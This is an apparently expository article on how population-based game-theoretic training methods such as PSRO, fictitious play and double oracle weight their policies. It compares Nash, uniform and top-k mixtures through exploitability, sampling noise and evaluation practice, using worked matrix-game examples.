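# Weighting a population of learned policies: Nash-equilibrium, uniform and top-k mixtures, and what they do to diversity

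## Populations of policies and the weights that combine them

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to an action or to a probability for each action. In reinforcement learning, a learner develops a policy by trial and error, adjusting it according to the scores its actions receive. When the score also depends on what an opponent does, as in poker, many training methods produce a population, which is a finite set of policies from successive rounds of training, rather than a single best policy. Using a population requires choosing how much weight to give each policy. During training, the weights determine which opponents the next policy practises against. After training, they determine how the finished policies are combined to play the game.

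Populations of policies are also used for problems that aren't games in the everyday sense. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the best-known family of these methods, lists applications to auctions, election security and the travelling salesman problem. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies the same methods to heuristics that language models discover.

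### Games, mixtures and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is a small example. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the row player earns:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Here each policy always plays the same move, either rock, paper or scissors. In a bigger game, a policy is a whole way of playing. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) gives "play defensively" as an example of a poker policy and "fold" as an example of an action. A population usually holds a tiny share of the policies the full game allows. The payoff table records the average result of each policy in the population against each listed opponent.

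A mixture gives each policy in the population a probability. To play a mixture, an agent draws one policy before the match and uses it for the whole match. The uniform mixture gives every policy the same probability.

A best response to a mixture is the policy that scores highest against it. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it scores 0.3 on average. Rock scores −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so paper is the best response. A single policy is always enough, because the average of several scores cannot exceed the highest of them.

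A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures, one for each player, such that neither player gains by changing theirs alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players put a third on each policy, and every policy earns 0 against that mixture. That 0 is the value of the game, the average payoff the row player can guarantee whatever the column player does. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value by the minimax theorem, which is the starting point of *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951).

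A Nash mixture is a mixture from an equilibrium of the payoff table. In a zero-sum game, it has the best worst-case result against the opponents in the table, but a policy missing from the table may still beat it badly.

Exploitability measures how badly. For each player, take the most that player could earn by switching to a best response from the full game while the other stays put, and subtract what the player earns now. Then average the two gains:

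exploitability = ½ × [(player 1's best-response payoff − player 1's current payoff) + (player 2's best-response payoff − player 2's current payoff)]

In a zero-sum game the two players' current payoffs cancel, so exploitability is half the sum of the payoffs the two best responders would get. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If both players always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1.

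Papers differ on whether to average the players' gains or add them up. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) use the average, which is what "exploitability" means from here on. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) uses the sum and calls it "regret". Muller and colleagues call the same sum "NashConv", and Bighashdel and colleagues note that work on two-player zero-sum games often calls it "exploitability" too. With two players the sum is exactly twice the average, so the pair of rock players scores 1 in one paper and 2 in another, and anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check first which measure each one uses.

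Exploitability measures a single mixture, so Zhang and colleagues evaluate a whole population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability in the full game that any mixture of its policies can reach. Suppose a population holds only rock and paper, with weight p on rock and 1 − p on paper. An opponent earns p by playing paper and 1 − 2p by playing scissors. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, so the population exploitability is 1/3.

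### Why training leaves a population behind

If strength were transitive, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, each policy that beat its predecessor would make it redundant, and there would be no reason to keep any but the latest. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B beat C while C beats A. A training run on rock-paper-scissors that starts from rock and always trains the next policy against the latest produces paper, then scissors, then rock again, even though each policy beats the one before it. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) warn in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that in many games this kind of self-play cycles or otherwise fails to converge.

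The newest policy may therefore lose to an old one, so the remedy is to keep the old policies and train the learner against them. Bighashdel and colleagues describe the same problem arising earlier in co-evolution, a branch of evolutionary computing that evolves several populations against one another. Researchers there encountered cycles and also forgetting, in which a trait that seems useless at one stage dies out, though it would have been useful later. They responded by building archives of past strategies. One archive from 2003, the "Nash memory", already picked out the equilibrium strategies among those found so far.

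With an archive of old opponents, the designer still has to choose how often the learner plays each one. Playing only the latest brings back the cycle, while playing all of them equally often may leave the learner spending much of its practice beating weak early policies that no serious opponent would use.

### One cycle of PSRO

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is the standard loop for growing a population. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it. An "oracle" in this literature is any procedure that returns a response to a given mixture. Each cycle has four steps:

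1. **Fill the payoff table.** Play the policies against one another and average the results. Only the missing entries need new matches. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and one population serves them both, a new policy joining K old ones adds K match-ups. The whole table grows faster: with n players and K policies each, it has K to the power n entries.
2. **Compute a mixture.** A meta-strategy solver, the rule that turns a payoff table into a mixture, sets the weights. "Solve for Nash" is one such rule and "weight all equally" is another.
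3. **Train a best response.** Freeze the existing policies. Before each practice match, draw an opponent from the mixture. Because the opponents no longer learn, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on it. In large games the result is only an approximate best response.
4. **Add the new policy** to the population and go back to the first step.

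In rock-paper-scissors, the loop with the Nash solver can start from rock alone, to which the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the Nash mixture of the two puts all its weight on paper, and the best response is scissors. Adding scissors makes the table the full game, and the Nash mixture then puts a third of its weight on each policy. No response earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the loop can stop.

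The algorithm stopped only after collecting every policy. Lanctot and colleagues use the same game to show that this can happen, though it would be infeasible in a real application. They also cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium needs a smaller share of the policies as play gets longer. PSRO depends on a similar property, since it needs a small population whose payoff table approximates the full game well.

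Papers also call the game defined by the payoff table the meta-game, the empirical game or the restricted game, and they call the mixture the meta-strategy.

### From fictitious play to PSRO

The oldest version of the idea is fictitious play. In the RAND report *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, Brown (1949) imagined two statisticians who know no game theory playing each other repeatedly. At each turn, each statistician plays whatever does best against the mixture of the opponent's plays to date. The report includes a worksheet for 25 steps of a 4-by-3 game, and Brown passed on an estimate that Harvard's Mark III computer could run 1,000 steps of a 40-by-40 game in under an hour.

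Fictitious play is usually cited to a chapter that Brown published in 1951. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players took turns updating, whereas nearly all later work has them update simultaneously. Robinson proved that both versions converge in two-player zero-sum games. As a population method, fictitious play keeps every past play, including repeats, and weights them all equally.

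*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm for a robotics problem. A robot must cross a mapped building while an adversary watches through sensors that the robot cannot detect. The robot's policies are routes and the adversary's are sensor placements. When the adversary has several sensors, there are far too many routes and placements to write out in one table. The algorithm starts with one route and one placement, finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to them, and adds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture. It repeats this until neither side has anything new to add, when the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

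On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. Solving the whole game directly as a linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the solver ran short of memory. On the smallest problem, double oracle was still about 30 times faster, with reported times of 1.9 seconds for double oracle and 56.8 seconds for the direct solver.

Lanctot and colleagues recognised that these methods share a loop and differ in one step, the choice of weights:

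- all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, the self-play that cycles
- equal weights give fictitious play
- Nash weights give double oracle

PSRO made the method for weighting policies replaceable. It also allowed deep reinforcement learning to be used for approximate best responses and simulated matches to be used for estimating payoffs. Lanctot and colleagues saw problems with both classical ways of choosing weights. Fictitious play ignores the payoffs when setting weights, and a best response to a Nash mixture can play badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. As a compromise, they proposed solvers that give every policy at least a minimum weight. Much of the later literature proposes other ways to set the weights.

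### Two uses for a mixture

A mixture in PSRO can supply the opponents for the next round of training and also be the output, which plays when training stops or which researchers score along the way. Wang and colleagues distinguish the solver that directs the search from the solver that evaluates its results, and note that much earlier work, including a paper from their own group, used one solver for both. Li and colleagues describe using a single solver as still standard practice.

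The best weights for one job need not be the best for the other. The population of rock and paper is enough to show it:

| Mixture | Exploitability in the full game | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (all paper) | 1 | Scissors |
| Uniform (half rock, half paper) | 1/2 | Paper |
| Least exploitable (1/3 rock, 2/3 paper) | 1/3 | Paper or scissors, tied |

As an output, the Nash mixture is the worst of the three, since an opponent with scissors wins every match. As a set of training opponents it is the best, because the response to it is certain to be scissors, the one policy the population lacks. Training against the uniform mixture just produces paper a second time. (Fictitious play gets out of this by counting the duplicate: the extra copies of paper shift the weights until scissors becomes the best response.)

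Experiments give evidence of the same split. Wang and Wellman ran PSRO with the least exploitable mixture of the population as the training target at every step. This mixture is by definition the ideal output, but it was a suboptimal target for finding new policies. They explain that it may change little from one cycle to the next, so the population gains less variety. The two roles are still related, since in the same paper training targets that were less exploitable in the full game than the Nash mixture generally led to faster progress, and only the least exploitable one backfired.

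Using separate solvers for training and evaluation may not always be better than using one. Li and colleagues used a program search driven by a language model to rewrite the two solvers independently, which produced different logic for each. When they simplified the resulting algorithm and used a single time-averaged solver for both jobs, exploitability typically fell by about 13% on games outside the search's training set. They changed other parts of the algorithm in the same step, so the shared solver may not account for the whole gain, but it evidently did no great harm in those games.

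## Computing Nash, uniform and top-k weights from match results

Uniform weights depend only on the number of policies. Nash and top-k weights depend on the payoff table, so the policies have to play their matches first.

Let A be the payoff matrix, where entry A_ij is the average payoff of policy i against policy j. In a symmetric zero-sum game, A_ji = −A_ij and A_ii = 0, so a population of K policies needs K(K − 1)/2 match-ups, or 45 for ten policies. When the game involves chance or the policies randomise, each match-up takes many matches. Muller and colleagues played 100 per entry in their poker experiments.

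### The linear program and its guarantee

A linear program maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. To find a Nash mixture, give each policy i an unknown weight p_i and solve:

- maximise v
- subject to p_1 A_1j + p_2 A_2j + … + p_K A_Kj ≥ v for every listed opponent j
- with every weight at least 0 and all the weights summing to 1

The sum in the second line is the mixture's average payoff against opponent j. At the optimum, v is the mixture's lowest average payoff against any listed opponent, and no other mixture has a higher minimum.

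The guarantee also holds if the opponent plays each policy j with probability q_j. The mixture then earns a weighted average of its results against the individual policies, and this average is at least v because each result is. No other mixture can guarantee more, because the opponent can solve the dual program, which minimises the most that any of the row player's policies can earn. By the minimax theorem, both programs have the same optimum. In a symmetric game that optimum is 0, because the players have the same options and their payoffs sum to zero.

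The program has one constraint for each opponent in the table, so a policy missing from the table can still beat the mixture.

### Copies and weak policies

Suppose a population holds rock, paper, scissors and an exact copy of scissors. Write r and p for the weights on rock and paper, and s for the combined weight on the two scissors policies. The constraints are:

- against rock: p − s ≥ v
- against paper: s − r ≥ v
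- against either scissors: r − p ≥ v

The three left-hand sides sum to 0, so v cannot be above 0. For v to equal 0, we need p ≥ s, s ≥ r and r ≥ p, so all three equal 1/3. The two scissors policies can split their combined weight of 1/3 in any proportion, and an even split gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6).

A top-k mixture keeps the k policies with the largest Nash weight and rescales their weights to sum to one. Starting from the even split, the rules compare as follows:

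| Mixture | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Copy | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Rock | 1/4 |
| Nash | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | All tied | 0 |
| Top-3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 | Paper | 1/5 |
| Top-2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Paper | 1/2 |

The uniform mixture plays scissors half the time because it counts the copy as a separate policy. Against this mixture, rock wins half the time and loses to paper a quarter of the time, for an average score of 1/4. The top-2 mixture leaves out scissors, so paper beats it half the time and ties otherwise.

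Weak policies distort uniform weights in a similar way. If we add m policies to plain rock-paper-scissors that lose to all three moves and tie with one another, uniform weighting gives each policy probability 1/(3 + m). An opponent who plays rock ties with rock, loses to paper, and beats scissors and all m weak policies, for an average payoff of m/(3 + m). The uniform mixture's exploitability is therefore 1/2 with three weak policies and 0.9 with 27. The Nash mixture still gives each original move probability 1/3 and the weak policies none, so its exploitability remains 0.

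This matters in PSRO because the first policies in a population are often random. Uniform weights keep them in the mixture permanently, though each one's share shrinks as the population grows.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy's expected payoff against the uniform mixture is the average of its row in the table. The highest row average is therefore the most that the uniform mixture can lose, on average, to any policy in the table. Uniform weights are a Nash mixture only when every row averages 0, as in plain rock-paper-scissors.

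### Choosing among several Nash mixtures

A table can have more than one Nash mixture, as it does when scissors is copied. All of them have the same worst-case payoff, so a linear-programming solver may return any of them, including (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), which gives the copy no weight. The choice affects which opponents a learner meets and which policies a top-k cut keeps.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed choosing the Nash mixture with the greatest entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is largest when the weights are most even. In the example, this rule selects (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). Adding a copy of scissors then leaves the total weight on scissors unchanged, and the two copies share it equally.

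Choosing the Nash mixture with the highest entropy always gives a single answer for a two-player zero-sum table. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) has a short proof. The Nash mixtures form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two Nash mixtures is also a Nash mixture. Entropy is strictly concave, so a blend of two different mixtures has more entropy than the average of their entropies. Two different Nash mixtures therefore cannot tie for the maximum, because a blend of them would have higher entropy than either.

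Balduzzi and colleagues wanted the mixture mainly to score agents. Their method, Nash averaging, scores each agent by its average payoff against the maximum-entropy Nash mixture. They illustrate it with three agents, where A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C and C nearly always beats A. When they add a copy of C, plain averaging ranks B first because it credits B twice for beating C. Nash averaging gives every agent a score of 0 with or without the copy.

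Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to results for 20 agents on 54 Atari environments, treating the choice of environment as the opponent's move. Human players tied for the top score, which they read as a sign that the benchmark contained too many games suited to existing agents. But a tie at the top was inevitable because all agents with positive Nash weight earn the same score. The method can separate those agents from the rest without ranking them against one another.

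Their payoffs are the log-odds of winning, and this choice affects the weights. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the Nash mixture puts 71% of its weight on C. With log-odds, it puts 85% there. The guarantee also changes, because a mixture that breaks even in expected log-odds may not break even in matches won.

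The maximum-entropy rule's equal treatment of copies doesn't carry over to games in which one player's gain is not the other's loss. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a counterexample based on the game of chicken, where two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight. In the original maximum-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. In the two other equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Duplicating "straight" lets the driver who goes straight split evenly between the two copies, which raises the total entropy of these equilibria to about 0.693. This is just above the 0.689 of the original equilibrium, so the rule no longer selects it.

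### Cutting the mixture down to k policies

The top-k rule starts from a Nash mixture and has three steps:

1. Sort the policies by Nash weight.
2. Keep the first k, or keep every policy whose weight is above a chosen threshold.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their sum.

If the game is symmetric, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the dropped policies had a total Nash weight of d, then the truncated mixture loses at most d/(1 − d) on average against each listed opponent. The full mixture earned at least 0 against each of these opponents, and the dropped policies contributed at most d of that, so the remaining policies contributed at least −d. Rescaling their weights to sum to 1 divides this contribution by 1 − d, which gives the bound.

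The scissors example reaches this limit twice. Top-2 drops a third of the weight and loses 1/2, while top-3 drops a sixth and loses 1/5. The limit depends on how much weight the cut removes, which k alone doesn't determine. A probability threshold has the same weakness. With 50 policies at 0.02 each, a threshold of 0.05 would remove them all. Capping the total dropped weight would control the loss directly.

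Dividing weight evenly among copies of a policy can make the truncated mixture more exploitable. Truncating the solution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) to its top 3 policies gives the ordinary rock-paper-scissors mixture, which has exploitability 0. Truncating the maximum-entropy solution the same way gives a mixture with exploitability 1/5, because it removes one copy of scissors and therefore half of the weight on scissors. Merging known copies before truncating, or starting from a Nash mixture that uses few policies, can avoid this problem.

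Removing one policy at a time can also keep a population small. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with "Nash clustering". The method finds a Nash mixture, sets aside the policies that have positive weight in it, and repeats this on the rest until no policies remain. It then deletes the policy with the least weight in the last group. In rock-paper-scissors with weak policies added, the three moves form the first group, and a weak policy is deleted first. Liu and colleagues reject the simpler rule of deleting the policy with the lowest average payoff, since that policy might be the only one that beats a dominant opponent. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, deleting policies at random instead gave clearly worse results.

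### Keeping a minimum weight on every policy

Projected replicator dynamics, the solver that Lanctot and colleagues introduced with PSRO, gives every policy at least a minimum weight. It adapts a model of evolution in which a type's share of a population grows when it does better than average. For a population of n policies, it works like this:

1. Start both players from some mixture, usually the uniform one.
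2. Compute each policy's average payoff against the other player's current mixture.
3. Subtract the average payoff of the player's own mixture, and multiply the difference by the policy's current weight. This gives the policy's rate of growth.
4. Change every weight by its rate of growth times a small step size.
5. If any weight has fallen below γ/n, replace the mixture with the closest one in which every weight is at least γ/n.
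6. Repeat from step 2.

With the copied scissors and uniform starting weights, rock earns 1/4, paper −1/4 and each scissors policy 0. The mixture earns 0. With a step size of 0.1, rock's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.25625 and paper's falls to 0.24375. The two copies of scissors earn the same payoff at every step, so their weights stay equal.

In rock-paper-scissors, the weights keep circling the equilibrium, so their average over time is more useful. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and Omidshafiei, 2019) cites the known result that, in zero-sum games, the time average of the unprojected dynamics converges to Nash equilibria in which every policy has positive weight. Muller and colleagues averaged the weights over 50,000 steps of size 0.001. They warn that the projection in step 5 may break the connection with Nash equilibrium.

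γ controls how far the result departs from Nash. At γ = 0 there is no minimum weight, and at γ = 1 the minimum is 1/n, so only the uniform mixture is possible. In the example with m weak policies, if each weak policy gets exactly the minimum and the three good moves share the rest equally, the mixture is exploitable for γ × m/(3 + m), which is γ times the amount for uniform weights.

Papers have run "projected replicator dynamics" with very different values of γ, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which value was used. Lanctot and colleagues tried several values in Leduc poker, using a parallel version of PSRO, and γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability. With ten policies, that value gives each policy a weight of at least 4%. Muller and colleagues set γ to one ten-billionth, which makes the minimum weight negligible, so the solver approximates a Nash equilibrium.

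Lanctot and colleagues also tested regret matching, which keeps running totals of how much more each policy would have earned than the current mixture. Policies with positive totals get weight in proportion to those totals, and the rest get none. The final mixture gives weight 1 − γ to this result and γ to the uniform mixture, so each policy again gets at least γ/n.

For games with many players, Muller and colleagues instead use α-Rank. A random walk moves between combinations of policies, mostly through switches that benefit one player, and α-Rank weights each combination by the share of time the walk spends there.

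### How noise changes the weights

So far the entries in the table have been exact, but in practice they are averages over a limited number of matches. Suppose the table contains only two policies, which are equally strong, but one has a measured lead of 0.02. The Nash mixture then puts all its weight on the apparent winner, however small the lead.

Such a lead can easily arise by chance. If each match scores 1 or −1 with equal probability, the standard error of the average after N matches is 1/√N. After 2,500 matches it is 0.02, so about one measurement in three would show a gap at least that large in either direction. Playing 10,000 matches halves the standard error, but a lead of 0.001 still has the same effect on the weights as a lead of 0.02. Only an exact tie would keep both policies in the mixture. Uniform weighting would give each policy a weight of one half regardless of the results.

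Sampling error also affects how Nash weights treat copies. If one scissors policy comes out 0.02 ahead of its duplicate in the measured table and the other entries are exact, the table has only one Nash mixture, which gives the duplicate no weight. Choosing the Nash mixture of greatest entropy therefore cannot restore an even split. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this choice treats copies evenly when they are exact copies in the table, but sampling error rarely leaves them exact.

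Weights can also jump when a result changes sign. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three policies in a cycle, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. As they reduce the third policy's advantage over the first towards zero, the Nash mixture approaches half on the first policy and half on the third. Once the first policy has the advantage, it beats both others and gets all the weight, so the third policy's weight drops from a half to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a smoother approximation to Nash that avoids such jumps, but it no longer treats copies evenly.

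Measurement errors affect the payoff guarantee much less than they affect the weights. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved that if every entry is within ε of its true value, no player can gain more than 2ε by leaving the measured equilibrium for another listed policy. The gain is the payoff for switching minus the payoff for staying, and each can be off by ε. In a symmetric zero-sum game the bound falls to ε, because a mixture's payoff against itself is exactly 0 and only the payoff for switching is uncertain. With the two equal policies, putting all the weight on one loses no payoff against either of them, but it harms whatever depends on the weights themselves, such as the variety of opponents the next policy trains against.

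Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, show that 8 log(2mn/δ)/ε² matches per entry are enough for an n-by-m table with payoffs between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, neither player can then gain more than ε by switching from the computed Nash mixture to another policy in the table. For a 10-by-10 table with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 6,600 matches per entry. With 100 matches per entry, the formula guarantees only ε = 0.81. This is a worst-case bound, so typical errors may be much smaller.

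Estimating the weights accurately can take more matches than finding a mixture with a good payoff. Maiti and colleagues estimate that telling which of two entries is larger takes roughly 1/gap² matches, which is 2,500 for a gap of 0.02 and grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. They also show that for some tables with three rows and two columns, just finding out which policies have positive weight takes a similar number of matches. This matters particularly for top-k rules, because their output depends on which policies are selected.

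### What each rule costs in matches

An exact Nash mixture can require every entry in the table. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, contrasts this with a rough approximation that needs only one row and one column:

1. Pick any policy for the row player, and test every column policy against it to find the best response.
2. Test every row policy against that column policy to find the best response to it.
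3. Let the row player split evenly between the first policy and the new one, while the column player uses the response from step 1.

Each player then plays a best response at least half the time. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, neither can gain more than 0.5 on average by switching. Because that is half the payoff range, the shortcut is too crude for most purposes. Top-k weights, which start from a Nash mixture, and standard projected replicator dynamics both need the same table.

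Liu and colleagues calculate that with N players, M policies for each and T matches per entry, the latest round of PSRO needs (M^N − (M − 1)^N) × T new matches. With ten policies per player and 1,000 matches per entry, that is 19,000 matches for two players and about 3.4 million for four. Training one new policy usually takes only around 10,000 matches.

Uniform weights require none of these matches during training. Liu and colleagues use one intermediate option, building a rough table from the results of a new policy's training games. They use this table to decide which old policy to delete, and to choose the final strategy, though it is less accurate than the full table. Standard PSRO took 1.8 times as long as their method on two-player Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and 6.2 times as long on the three-player version.

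Training with uniform weights saves matches only if the final output doesn't need the full table of match results either. Standard PSRO fills in the missing entries each round, so a whole run fills the table exactly once. A designer who trains with uniform weights, keeps every policy and then wants a Nash mixture must play all the same match-ups at the end.

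## Judging which weights are better

Playing matches to fill a payoff table is worthwhile only if the resulting weights are better than uniform ones. "Better" can mean that the weights give a less exploitable mixture, or that training with them leads to lower population exploitability. Published comparisons have often confused these two meanings.

### A game in which uniform weights beat Nash weights

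Wang and colleagues separate the two with a symmetric zero-sum game of three strategies, in which the row player earns:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **a2** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **a3** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Since a2 beats both of the others, both players always play a2 at equilibrium. Suppose a population contains only a1 and a3, and let q be the weight on a3. An opponent who can play any of the three earns 0.1 + 1.9q by playing a2, 3 − 3q by playing a3, and never more than 0 by playing a1. The mixture's exploitability is therefore the larger of the first two amounts. The first rises with q and the second falls, so exploitability is lowest where they are equal, at q = 29/49.

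| Mixture of a1 and a3 | Weight on a3 | Best response | Exploitability | Sum over both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | a2 | 2 | 4 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | a3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Least exploitable | 0.59 | a2 or a3, tied | 1.22 | 2.45 |

Wang and colleagues add up the players' gains, so their scale is that of the last column.

As with the population of rock and paper, the Nash mixture does worst of the three. It puts all its weight on a3, which loses by 2 to a2, a policy that isn't in the table. The other two mixtures keep some weight on a1, which is the weaker policy in the table but loses to a2 by only 0.1.

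The Nash mixture can even be the most exploitable mixture available. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give a game in which b2 beats b1 by 1, while b3 beats b1 by 2 and b2 by 5. If the population is b1 and b2, the Nash mixture is all b2, which loses to b3 by 5. Moving weight from b2 to b1 reduces the loss, so the least exploitable mixture is all b1, with an exploitability of 2. The population's payoff table gives no reason to prefer b1, because it includes only b1's loss to b2.

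Both games were designed to show the gap, but the same version of the paper also reports it in small sets of strategies drawn at random from Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. In five samples of five strategies per player, the Nash mixture had an average exploitability of 0.29, and a local search found mixtures averaging 0.16. With nine strategies per player, the averages were 0.25 and 0.18. There were only five samples of each size, and PSRO doesn't pick its policies at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is in a real training run.

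### What a new policy does to each measure

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "population exploitability". Wang and colleagues call the least exploitable mixture the "minimum-regret constrained profile", a term from a 2010 paper by Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman, and measure a population by that profile's regret. The two measures differ only in whether they average or add up the players' gains.

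Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the population. Adding a policy can never raise it, because every old mixture is still available with zero weight on the new policy. Yao and colleagues also prove that population exploitability is zero exactly when some mixture of the population is an equilibrium of the full game.

The Nash mixture has no such protection. A new policy changes the payoff table, and the new Nash mixture may drop an old policy that happened to do well against something nobody has found yet. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2, and strategies 1 and 3 tie:

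| Population | Nash mixture | Its exploitability | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All on 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | All on 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | All on 3 | 0 | 0 |

After one round of double oracle, the population is better but the Nash mixture is twice as exploitable. When McAleer and colleagues extended the example to nine strategies, the Nash mixture became more exploitable in every round except the last. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that the increase can be arbitrarily large before the algorithm converges.

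This matters because researchers usually stop PSRO long before it converges. In a continuous-action "hill-climbing" game that earlier work had identified as hard for PSRO, McAleer and colleagues found that the Nash mixture became more exploitable than a random starting policy and took roughly 5 million episodes of training to return to that level. Stopping earlier would have left a mixture more exploitable than the untrained policy.

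A Nash mixture can be exploitable even when population exploitability is zero. Yao and colleagues state that a Nash mixture of the table is then an equilibrium of the full game, but this is true of at least one Nash mixture, not necessarily all of them. Suppose strategy x ties with y and z, and z beats y by 1. Always playing x is an equilibrium of the full game, so a population of x and y has population exploitability zero. Its table contains only ties, so every mixture is a Nash mixture, including always playing y, which loses to z by 1. The Nash mixture with the greatest entropy, half x and half y, loses to z by 1/2.

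### Finding the least exploitable mixture

In a two-player zero-sum game, the linear program for Nash weights can find this mixture if it has one constraint for each opponent policy in the full game, instead of one for each opponent in the table. McAleer and colleagues solve it this way for matrix games. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as non-convex, meaning that a search can get stuck at a mixture that isn't the best, as their own local search can. The description fits games in general, but their experiments are on two-player zero-sum games, where a linear program would give the exact answer whenever the full game is small enough to write out.

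Poker and most other games of interest have far too many policies for that. McAleer and colleagues adapt a method that needs only best responses:

1. Start with uniform weights on the population.
2. Find a best response to the current mixture, using any policy in the full game.
3. Shift weight towards the policies that do better against that response.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of updates.

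When reinforcement learning supplies the response, each repetition of step 2 requires a full training run. One Leduc poker experiment used 100 best responses per round, where standard PSRO needs one for each player. Anytime PSRO, a version that needs less computation, keeps a single learned opponent and trains it a little further between changes of weights. This version loses the guarantee that exploitability won't increase, although exploitability rarely increased in the experiments.

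All of these methods need information from outside the payoff table. In Wang and colleagues' game, the weight of 0.59 on a3 depends on how a2 performs, so a designer who has only a1 and a3 cannot calculate it. Population exploitability is therefore a good measure of how well training has explored the game, but it can understate how exploitable the mixture is that someone with only the table would play.

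### Using the same solver to score every population

A researcher can compare Nash and uniform weights for choosing training opponents by running PSRO with each and plotting exploitability after every round. The researcher must also choose which mixture's exploitability to plot. Most researchers have used the mixture each run was training against, which is the Nash mixture for double oracle and the uniform mixture for fictitious play.

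Wang and colleagues show what goes wrong by running both algorithms on their three-strategy game, starting from a1:

| Round | Double oracle's policies | Nash score | Fictitious play's policies | Uniform score | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | 3 | a1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | a1, a3 | 2 | a1, a3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | a1, a3, a2 | 0 | a1, a3, a3 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 4 | (finished) | 0 | a1, a3, a3, a2 | 1.03 | 0 |
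| 5 | (finished) | 0 | a1, a3, a3, a2, a2 | 0.82 | 0 |

The populations are identical in round 2, but if each algorithm is judged by its own mixture, fictitious play scores 1.5 and double oracle 2 (lower is better), so fictitious play seems to be learning faster. In round 3 its score improves again, although it has only added a second copy of a3. By round 4 it has a2, and with it the equilibrium, but its score is still above 1. Uniform scoring therefore overstates fictitious play's progress in rounds 2 and 3 and understates it in round 4.

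Their remedy, a consistency rule, is to use one solver to score every population, regardless of which solver chose the training opponents. Scoring both runs with Nash weights gives each a score of 2 in round 2, and also shows that fictitious play finds a2 one round later than double oracle.

Consistency alone isn't enough, because some solvers are a poor way to score any population. Equal weights on a1, a2 and a3 have an exploitability of 0.7, even though the population contains the equilibrium. With a solver that picks only the newest policy, the rest of the population doesn't affect the score. Population exploitability would be the ideal score, and Wang and colleagues suggest approximating it when it takes too much computation. They apply every solver in the comparison to every population, add up each solver's exploitabilities, and score all the runs with the solver that has the lowest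 total. They also allow the choice of solver to differ between rounds.

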